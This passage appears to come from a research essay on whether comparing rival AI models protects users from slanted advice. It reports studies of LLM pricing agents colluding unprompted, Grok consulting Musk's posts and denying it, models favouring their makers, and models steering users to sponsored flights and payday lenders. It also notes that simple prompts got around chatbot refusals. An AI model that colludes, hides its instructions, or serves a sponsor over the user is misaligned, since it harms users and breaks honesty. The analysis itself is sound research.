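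This condition is demanding because it excludes many of the conflicts of interest that make users want protection. For example, a drug maker's bonus for selling its own drug isn't part of any patient's or doctor's utility, so a large bonus violates the condition.

New users can also lower existing users' utility in the anonymous game. In the example behind Theorem 5.2, a provider tells its only user which of two equally likely states is true, and she gets a utility of 1. Then a second user with the same preferences joins, and the provider wants the second user to take no action. Revealing the state to both would give the provider at most 0.25, while saying nothing gives it 2/3, so it says nothing and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. The example has only one provider, so it doesn't show how often a rival would prevent this. In the personalised game, existing users keep their full guarantee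 whoever joins (Theorem 5.1).

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on the OpinionQA survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. They defined an answer's utility for a group as the share of the group that chose it, and its utility for a model as the probability the model gave it. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups better than the best single model or a simple average did, and the match improved with more models. Among political groups, "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest to match.

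Strong alignment fitted worse, with errors about 30 to 40 per cent larger. The multiplier 1/λ for the worst-served political group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude. But even with a multiplier of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.70, so the guarantee would be weak. The researchers also defined the models' utilities so that they could be separated by user, and the models weren't competing for users. The test therefore covers only whether opinions overlap in the way the guarantee requires.

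The theory doesn't cover routers, but it suggests that a router that hides who is asking moves the market towards the anonymous game, where the user's protection depends on a much stricter condition. Such a router prevents a provider from offering one customer better answers without offering them to all the router's customers. The user can tell the model about herself in her question, but the provider must have a reason to use that information in her favour.

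### Providers that don't commit

In the proof of Theorem 1, a provider gains by switching to better advice because the user notices the switch and relies on it. If the provider can still change its answer after seeing her question, she has no reason to trust its promise of better advice, because it could break the promise whenever that benefits the provider.

Collina and colleagues treat a provider's commitment as covering its safety layer and refusal policy as well as the trained model. A company that rewrites its model's instructions every week therefore commits for only a week at a time. A downloaded model is a firmer commitment, since its maker can't alter the user's copy. But everyone who downloads it gets the same model, which puts them in the anonymous game.

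Economists have studied several biased experts who make no commitment at all. Much depends on whether the listener can check what they tell her.

Suppose an expert can withhold facts but can't lie. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated listener may not need a second expert if she knows which facts matter and what the expert wants, because she can treat silence as bad news. For example, a company with an excellent drug trial publishes it, so a doctor assumes that any unpublished trial went less well. Companies with fairly good trials then have a reason to publish too, and this continues until only the worst results remain hidden and the doctor is right to assume the worst about them.

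This fails if the doctor doesn't know that the trial took place. Competition isn't generally enough to protect a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can be if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some expert wants it known.

Consulting more experts can even make the listener worse off, because she may learn less from a larger group. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions, when disclosing evidence is costly, each expert reveals less if the others reveal more.

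Economists call advice *cheap talk* when the doctor can't check the experts' statements and the experts can say anything without penalty. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) considers two experts who speak in turn about a choice on a single scale, such as the dose of a drug. There is no equilibrium in which they reveal everything they know. If both experts want a higher dose than the doctor does, consulting both never helps. If one wants a higher dose and the other a lower one, consulting both always helps, and full disclosure becomes possible when they can rebut each other. A doctor can arrange something similar to rebuttal by showing each model the other's answer.

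Two experts who report simultaneously on a quantity that varies along a single scale can sometimes reveal everything they know about it, because a lie would contradict the other expert's report. In a 1999 draft, Battaglini shows that the equilibria in which this happens break down if the experts have even a tiny chance of making an honest mistake. This is a serious weakness when the experts are language models, because their answers can disagree through random error.

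Honest answers are easier to get when a question has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that full disclosure is then generally possible, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a doctor must choose both the dose and the length of a treatment. One company wants a higher dose than she does but has no stake in the length. Another wants a longer treatment but has no stake in the dose. She can ask the first company's model about the length and the second's about the dose, and neither company gains from a false answer.

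The same method works for less convenient biases if the doctor asks each expert about a suitable combination of dose and length. For two experts whose utility falls with the squared distance from their ideal outcome, the draft's condition is that their ideal points are linearly independent, meaning that the two points do not lie on one straight line through the doctor's own ideal. Two companies that care only about the dose fail this condition, even if one wants it higher and the other lower.

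Battaglini's model allows the state to be any point in the plane, but real quantities have limits. A dose can't be negative, for example, so two reports might combine into an impossible case and leave the doctor unsure which one was wrong. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) study this problem for more general sets of possible states.

Full disclosure is also only one possible outcome of cheap talk. There is always another equilibrium in which the experts say nothing useful and the listener ignores them. Theorem 1 is much stronger in this respect because, with commitment, it covers every equilibrium.

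### Providers that collude

In a Nash equilibrium, no provider gains by changing its behaviour alone, but several might gain by changing together. For example, the five providers in the simulated price war would all have done better, and the user worse, if they had kept to the compromise.

Providers might reach this compromise without any agreement. The first provider to abandon it gets 0.78 instead of 0.70. But if that provider expects its rivals to respond with their next releases, it also expects to get only 0.38 in every later round, 0.32 less than under the compromise. A patient provider would therefore stay with the compromise. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. It depends on companies watching and responding to one another, which competition also requires.

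Collusion doesn't always hurt the user. If two drug makers pooled their profits, they would earn the same bonus whichever of their drugs the doctor prescribed, so they would want her to choose the better one. But they would still want her to prescribe a drug even to patients who don't need one.

Recent experiments on collusion between language models have the models set prices for simulated firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents set prices in a two-firm market for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in their instructions made a substantial difference.

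Larger groups of agents can collude too. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had five firms run by GPT-4 choose how much to produce, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash equilibrium. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically refined instructions made collusion more stable, and the agents kept colluding in markets new to them.

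It is unclear whether differences between rivals prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high, and making the agents differ weakened the collusion. A difference in model size alone didn't help, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's price. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* concludes that mixing different models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

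These results are only indirect evidence about advice. A firm can see a rival's price cut immediately, but it might need thousands of test questions to notice that a rival's medical advice has become less slanted. A tacit agreement about answers would therefore be harder to enforce than one about prices. It would also work only if nearly every provider took part. If the providers outside the group satisfy market alignment by themselves and act independently, the argument behind Theorem 1 still applies and the user is protected.

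### A user who misreads the answers

The user in Theorem 1 knows how each model behaves before she asks her question and has an accurate idea of how likely each state of the world is. Collina and colleagues suggest that in practice she learns about a model's behaviour indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has answered her and others.

Advice can't make such a user worse off on average, because she can ignore it whenever it is uninformative. A naive user doesn't have this protection. In the earlier trial example, where 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a naive judge convicts whenever a test comes out "guilty", without asking how the prosecutor chose the test. The prosecutor can then order a worthless test that comes out "guilty" for everyone. She convicts all 100 and is right 30 times. With no evidence, she would have acquitted everyone and been right 70 times. If the defence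 lawyer responds with a test that comes out "innocent" for everyone, she has two contradictory results and has still learned nothing about which defendants are guilty.

Theorem 5 doesn't remove this problem. It allows for a user who sometimes chooses the wrong option, but it still assumes that she draws the correct conclusions from everything the models tell her.

Milgrom and Roberts found that when a user can verify facts, rivals with opposed interests can reduce how much she has to infer for herself. If one model leaves out a drug's side effects, its rival has a reason to mention them, so she doesn't have to work out what the omission meant.

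A user can also judge models by their results, as the user in Theorem 6 does. A hospital that recorded how patients fared under each model's advice could select the best model without understanding its slant. This requires measurable outcomes, and enough of them to distinguish a slant from chance. Patients' recoveries may meet these conditions, but a voter who asks several models which party has the better economic policy may never find out which of them misled her.

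## Do rival models have different biases, or the same ones?

A voter who asked two leading AI models whom to support in the 2026 US midterm elections could have received nearly opposite advice. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of almost 500 races by Convovo, a research and design studio. Using the companies' developer interfaces, the researchers told each model to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

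Anyone who consulted both models would have seen that they couldn't both be neutral. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same direct question, but simple prompts got around the refusal and produced largely the same recommendations. Even a voter who wanted only background might have received a one-sided selection of information. ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion and sometimes overlooked the Republican candidate, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

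Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment. Advice that goes against a model's usual slant is better evidence than advice that follows it, so a voter learns more when Grok, which rarely recommends Democrats, recommends one than when GPT recommends the same person.

### Political slants that rivals share

Earlier versions of the two models looked much less opposed when asked about issues. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the newspaper asked for 30-word answers, and a reporter scored whether each one gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

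| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave one right-leaning answer, which made up 3 per cent of its total, so there were probably about 30 questions, and small differences between models mean little. But the overall lean to the left is clear. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as a model with conservative principles, but a user who chose it as a counterweight to ChatGPT would mostly not have got one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.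 A user who compared these two models, one American and one Chinese, would have found them in agreement. Gemini would have been the most useful second opinion, because it usually set out both sides.

Other research finds a common lean, at least on some questions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that all nine leaned the same way on eight of them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3 per cent of models in the left-libertarian quarter of a political map, but according to its title, the measured bias depends on the test. For example, the results differ between choosing candidates and discussing issues. A shared lean on such questions isn't necessarily an error, but a user can't discover it by comparing models that all have it.

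Models also react to who supports a policy. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had four models score the same policies under different endorsements.

| Model | Endorsed by the EU | Endorsed by China | Endorsed by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

Some users might think it reasonable to distrust a policy that Russia supports, but comparing the three American models doesn't help a user who wants the policy itself judged. Any weighted average of their scores is at least 12 points lower when China endorses a policy than when the EU does. Market alignment would fail for this user on this question because all three models err in the same direction, though comparing them with DeepSeek would reveal the slant.

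### Censorship and the language of the question

DeepSeek is a poor adviser on Chinese politics. China requires AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. The American models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable.

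A user can notice a refusal without consulting a second model, but false answers are harder to catch. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An American model would probably have exposed the error, since only 6 to 10 per cent of the American models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. A second Chinese model would have been a less dependable check because its maker is subject to the same rules.

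These models date from 2023 and early 2025. The newer *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that four Chinese models often evaded political questions in Chinese without refusing to answer, for example by referring the user to official channels. Such evasions made up 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese but 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate the censorship.

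Some of this influence reaches American models too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu point to widely used training data, which contains Chinese government positions, as a likely route. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine also shifted with the language of the question, in the same pattern across three models. Someone who asks three rival models in one language may therefore get the same bias from all three. She could learn more by asking one of them again in another language than by asking a fourth model.

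### An owner's opinions

The clearest documented case of a model deferring to its owner is Grok 4. When Willison asked it in July 2025 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). A few days later, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that when users asked what the model thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it. According to xAI, it therefore looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

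A rival model's answer could have shown the user that the two models disagreed, but the user could see why from Grok's visible list of searches, which showed it looking up Musk's opinions. Asking Grok directly didn't help, because it denied having instructions to consult Musk's opinions, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. AFP also found that Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions, so a user who tested it on a few others could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

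The New York Times tested how Grok's political answers changed as xAI revised its system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. Reporters asked 41 political questions under each of the prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. A company can evidently change its model's slant without training a new model, so a user's earlier comparison with a rival may already be out of date.

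### Favouring the company that made the model

Most companies have more to gain from a model's opinion of them than from its opinion on taxes. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 different requests, such as to judge whether the story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was.

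The researchers adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model's answers generally were. As a simplified example, suppose that on a favourability scale from 0 to 1, Grok's answers average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies, while rival models' answers average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets. Grok's answers are 0.10 more favourable to xAI than to the other companies, and its rivals' answers are 0.05 less favourable, so Grok's partiality is 0.15.

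That is close to the actual estimate for xAI, 0.148. DeepSeek's was 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one of the most extreme examples, they showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts and asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. It answered "No changes needed" and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk".

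This effect is usually too small to recognise in a single conversation, and two answers can differ by as much for many other reasons. But the user can avoid the slant without detecting it, by asking a model from a company that the story doesn't concern. Her choice of company still matters, because the measure can't distinguish a model that is soft on its maker from one that is harsh on its maker's rivals. It also can't detect any leniency towards AI companies that all seven models share, since it only compares them with one another.

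At all four companies with a significant effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. The companies may have improved their models, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. It is also unclear whether anyone intended the partiality. Finke and Casper note that Anthropic, in its published principles, tells Claude to be cautious about causing reputational harm to Anthropic, but a model could also learn partiality from favourable text about its maker.

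Models may favour themselves partly because they are told which model they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with their own name or a rival's. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each made the self-flattering match 87 to 98 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used the developer interface, where no system prompt told it which model it was. The preference returned when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and switched to Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini.

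Matching words is very different from giving advice, though Lehr and colleagues also found the preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Three models that each favour themselves will disagree, as the rival drug makers' models do, and the disagreement reveals their bias. The company running a council or marketplace router can write the system prompt, so it may be able to remove or redirect this preference.

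### Sponsored and famous products

A company that builds an app on someone else's model can also add its own bias. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a system prompt from a fictional travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt suggested that the model favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

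Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Although Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rate of these four, it failed to disclose sponsorship 98 per cent of the time in a related test.

Switching models inside the same app is therefore weak protection, because the new model receives the same instruction. The user would do better to ask in an app whose owner has no deal with the airlines. She can also ask for a neutral comparison table first. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent on average for ten open models, and from 53 per cent to zero for two OpenAI models.

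The same researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest rates, and then had a user describe money troubles. Without a protective request from the user, the two OpenAI models named such a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8 per cent of theirs. In that app, a second or third model would only have repeated the harmful suggestion.

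Models can favour the same products even without a sponsor. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend skincare products with identical specifications, and all three chose well-known brands every time, though a competitor could overcome this preference with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that when seven models wrote programs that needed speech recognition, more than 78 per cent of the programs used Google's service. Google benefits from this bias even when another company's model writes the program, and a programmer could not have discovered it by asking one of the other models.

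### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure shared errors more exactly with exam questions than with brand preferences or political leanings, which are hard to call right or wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

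| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. Two models from different companies typically departed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65.

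Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so a user who consults only the best models will find their shared mistakes harder to spot. Brand names can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

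Random choice is a lenient baseline, because some wrong answers attract nearly every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter one. For each question in ten benchmarks, it estimated how often other models choose the same wrong answer, and counted only the agreement beyond that. Across 38 models, pairs still failed together more than this baseline predicts, but the excess was modest. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 is the maximum, it averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how different the models were.

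Forecasts appear to be much more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are in effect "a single oracle with noise". He had the three models estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78.

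That conclusion goes too far, because the definition of error itself produces a high correlation. If two people ignored the questions and wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1, both errors would be negative whenever an event happened and positive whenever it didn't. If half the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 1/4 and the random numbers a variance of 1/12, so their errors would have a correlation of (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, even though the two people share no bias. The résumé result has a milder version of the same problem, since the researchers subtract the same human rating from both models' ratings.

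Spiro's better evidence is that all three models erred in the same direction. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the probability of an event by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging the three forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose three models each get 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, and all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, about half as often as one model.

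Now suppose all three models get the same 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong because their training data has the same gap. On the other 900, each model is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others, so each still gets 200 questions wrong in total.

| | Independent errors | Common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
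| They are wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| The majority is wrong when they split two to one | 20% | 11.1% |

The majority vote gets only a little worse, but unanimous answers are wrong nine times as often. A user who assumes the models are independent will be far too confident when they all agree. In this example she should even trust a two-to-one majority slightly more than a unanimous answer, because the models split only on questions outside the blind spot.

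For numerical forecasts, the usual approach is to average. If each of n models has errors with variance σ², and every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

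With three models and Spiro's figure of 0.78, m is 3/2.56, or about 1.2. Adding more models hardly helps, since m can't exceed 1/0.78, or about 1.3. The calculation is valid even though the correlation doesn't prove a shared bias. Much of the remaining error may come from the uncertainty of the future, which averaging more advisers can't remove.

### Why models err alike

Spiro suggests three causes. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, they use similar methods to make the models helpful, and the models have similar designs. He didn't try to separate these causes.

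*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when a rare group is missing from the data that several models share. To take a medical example, suppose that one patient record in 1,000 shows a certain side effect. A random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such case. If three companies train on the same sample, that is also the chance that all three models miss the side effect. If each company collected its own 1,000 records, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Retraining on records that contain no such case can't correct the omission.

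Companies may also train models on one another's answers. The Decoder suggests this, or shared data, as a likely reason Grok gives so many left-leaning answers despite Musk's wishes. Finke and Casper's collection includes a news story about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek improperly harvested its data. A company that copies a rival's answers could also copy the rival's slants, which would make the two models poor checks on each other.

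Models from different companies that make the same exam mistakes won't necessarily share a slant towards one company. OpenAI gains nothing when GPT gets an exam question wrong, but each company has a reason to protect its own reputation and products. Models can make the same mistakes in chemistry and still disagree about a scandal at xAI. If two models usually agree, even in their mistakes, an unexpected disagreement may be a better sign that one of them is slanted than it would be if they often disagreed. The exam results are more relevant to slants that come from shared data, such as the preference for famous brands.

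### Choosing models that differ

Answers that sound different are not a reliable sign of independence. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of their 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the models in two ways. One measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The other used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

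(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If the texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, for example, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. The researchers then used scrambled copies of the answers to remove the part of the distance due only to character frequency.

Models that were further apart on the corrected measure shared fewer failures in all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning. The most different pairs had 48 per cent fewer shared failures beyond chance than the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost none of the variation in shared failures. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a group of models chosen this way gives better answers, and few users could do the calculation themselves.

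A hospital could test this more directly by putting past cases with known outcomes to several models and counting how often each pair makes the same mistake. It should avoid pairing two products built on the same underlying model, and it shouldn't accept a much less accurate model just because its errors are unusual.

To detect slants that serve a model maker's interests, the doctor should consider who gains from the answer. When asking about a drug, she could consult a model from its maker, one from the maker of a rival drug, and one from a company that sells neither. On a question about China, an American and a Chinese model make a better pair than two American ones, and it may help to ask in both languages. If two models disagree in line with their makers' interests, she has reason to discount both recommendations. Advice against a drug is stronger evidence when it comes from the drug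 maker's own model than when it comes from a competitor's.

Sometimes the best second opinion comes from people. Spiro tested three models on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and compared them with the site's combined human forecast. On a measure of squared error where lower is better, the human forecast scored 0.084 and the best model scored 0.161. The models received only the text of each question, while the human forecasters could also follow the news, so the comparison was unequal. But a user who wants a second opinion doesn't need an equal comparison, and may gain more from people who have new information than from another model that lacks it.

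## Do people decide better when they see several answers?

In the experiments run so far, people did slightly better with three AI advisers than with one, but they trusted unanimous advice too much. In the most direct test, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 online workers made a series of predictions with AI advice.

### One, three or five advisers

In the main study, 260 of these people answered 50 questions each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person was assigned one of three things to predict: whether someone in the United States around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each question, participants read a short profile, made their own prediction, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final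 answer.

The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots from rival companies, and none was designed to mislead. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of tests, such as whether the person is over 40. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each prediction based on the three factors that most influenced it. Each tree got exactly 35 of the 50 questions right, so a larger panel offered more opinions but not more accurate advisers.

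Participants' first predictions were right 64 per cent of the time. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64 per cent with one adviser and 68 per cent with three. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one in either task, and the number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending.

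These gains are small. Anyone who copied a single adviser's answer to every question would have scored 70 per cent, more than the typical participant scored in the dating task with three advisers.

Larger panels did not make people much more likely to follow the advice. In the income task, when the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 54 per cent of the time with one adviser, 64 with three and 60 with five. In the other two tasks, the rates were between 33 and 45 per cent. None of the differences between panel sizes was statistically significant.

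### Unanimous panels and single dissenters

Agreement among the advisers mattered far more than their number. The table shows how often participants gave up their first answer when most of the panel disagreed with it.

| Task | All 3 agree | 2 of 3 agree | All 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | 3 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
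| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter in a panel of three roughly halved the rate of switching. In a panel of five, a single dissenter reduced it significantly for reoffending and dating, but not for income.

Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a group *conformity*. People may conform because they take the majority as evidence or because they feel pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba found signs of both. One participant wrote about a majority, "I felt I had to go along". In a second study with 88 more people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone didn't change accuracy or how much people relied on them.

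Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was often sensible. The danger is in following one that is wrong. For panels of three, the next table separates participants who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: unanimous | Same, with one dissenter | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice: unanimous | Same, with one dissenter |
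|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Suppose the best treatment for a patient is an old generic drug, and a doctor correctly leans towards it. Judging by these figures, she will probably follow the models' advice if three with similar slants all recommend newer drugs. She would be much more likely to stay with the generic if one model argued for it.

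The right-hand columns show that dissent also has a downside, which a misaligned provider could exploit. If two models correctly warn against the provider's drug, an objection from the provider's own model may be enough to stop a doctor who already favours the drug from changing her mind. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that second opinions from people had a similar effect, making participants rely less on an AI whether or not it was right.

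Tsuchiya and Baba did not decide which questions would split the panel. The advisers probably disagreed more on hard questions, so some of the difference between unanimous and divided panels may come from how hard the questions were. The evidence that one dissenter helps people keep a right answer is also weaker for panels of five, where the differences were not statistically significant.

When five advisers split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones in any task. In the income task, participants' confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6.

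### Two AI teammates in a trivia tournament

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied advisers closer to commercial chatbots. They had 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams, and each team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On bonus questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw each agent's answer, explanation and confidence score before making a final choice.

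The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. A randomly chosen agent would have been right 59.4 per cent of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have scored 77.6 per cent, so the players contributed more than a choice between the agents.

When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time, but they switched only 45 per cent of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right. Disagreement made teams cautious, so they sometimes missed good advice.

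Teams did worst when one agent repeated their mistake and the other gave the correct answer. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of these 31 cases. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be certain, but confirmation from one model seems to have outweighed a correct objection from the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A user who keeps asking until some model agrees with her will often find one. If each of five models has an independent one-in-five chance of backing her mistake, at least one will do so 67 per cent of the time.

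Teams rarely made the opposite error of dropping a right answer for an agent's wrong one. The published rates imply that this happened 11 times, always when the two agents disagreed with each other. In eight of those cases, neither agent had supported the team's answer. Gor and colleagues write that teams were also misled when the agents agreed on a wrong answer, but their detailed figures include no such case.

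When the agents' answers conflicted, teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right about nine times in ten, while teams that went by the agents' confidence scores did little better than chance. Players also tended to prefer explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the wording of the question, although neither was a good sign that the answer was correct. A provider could easily train a model to write this way. Explanations that tied the answer to specific clues in the question were a better guide, and players gave them some weight.

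### When an adviser argues for the wrong side

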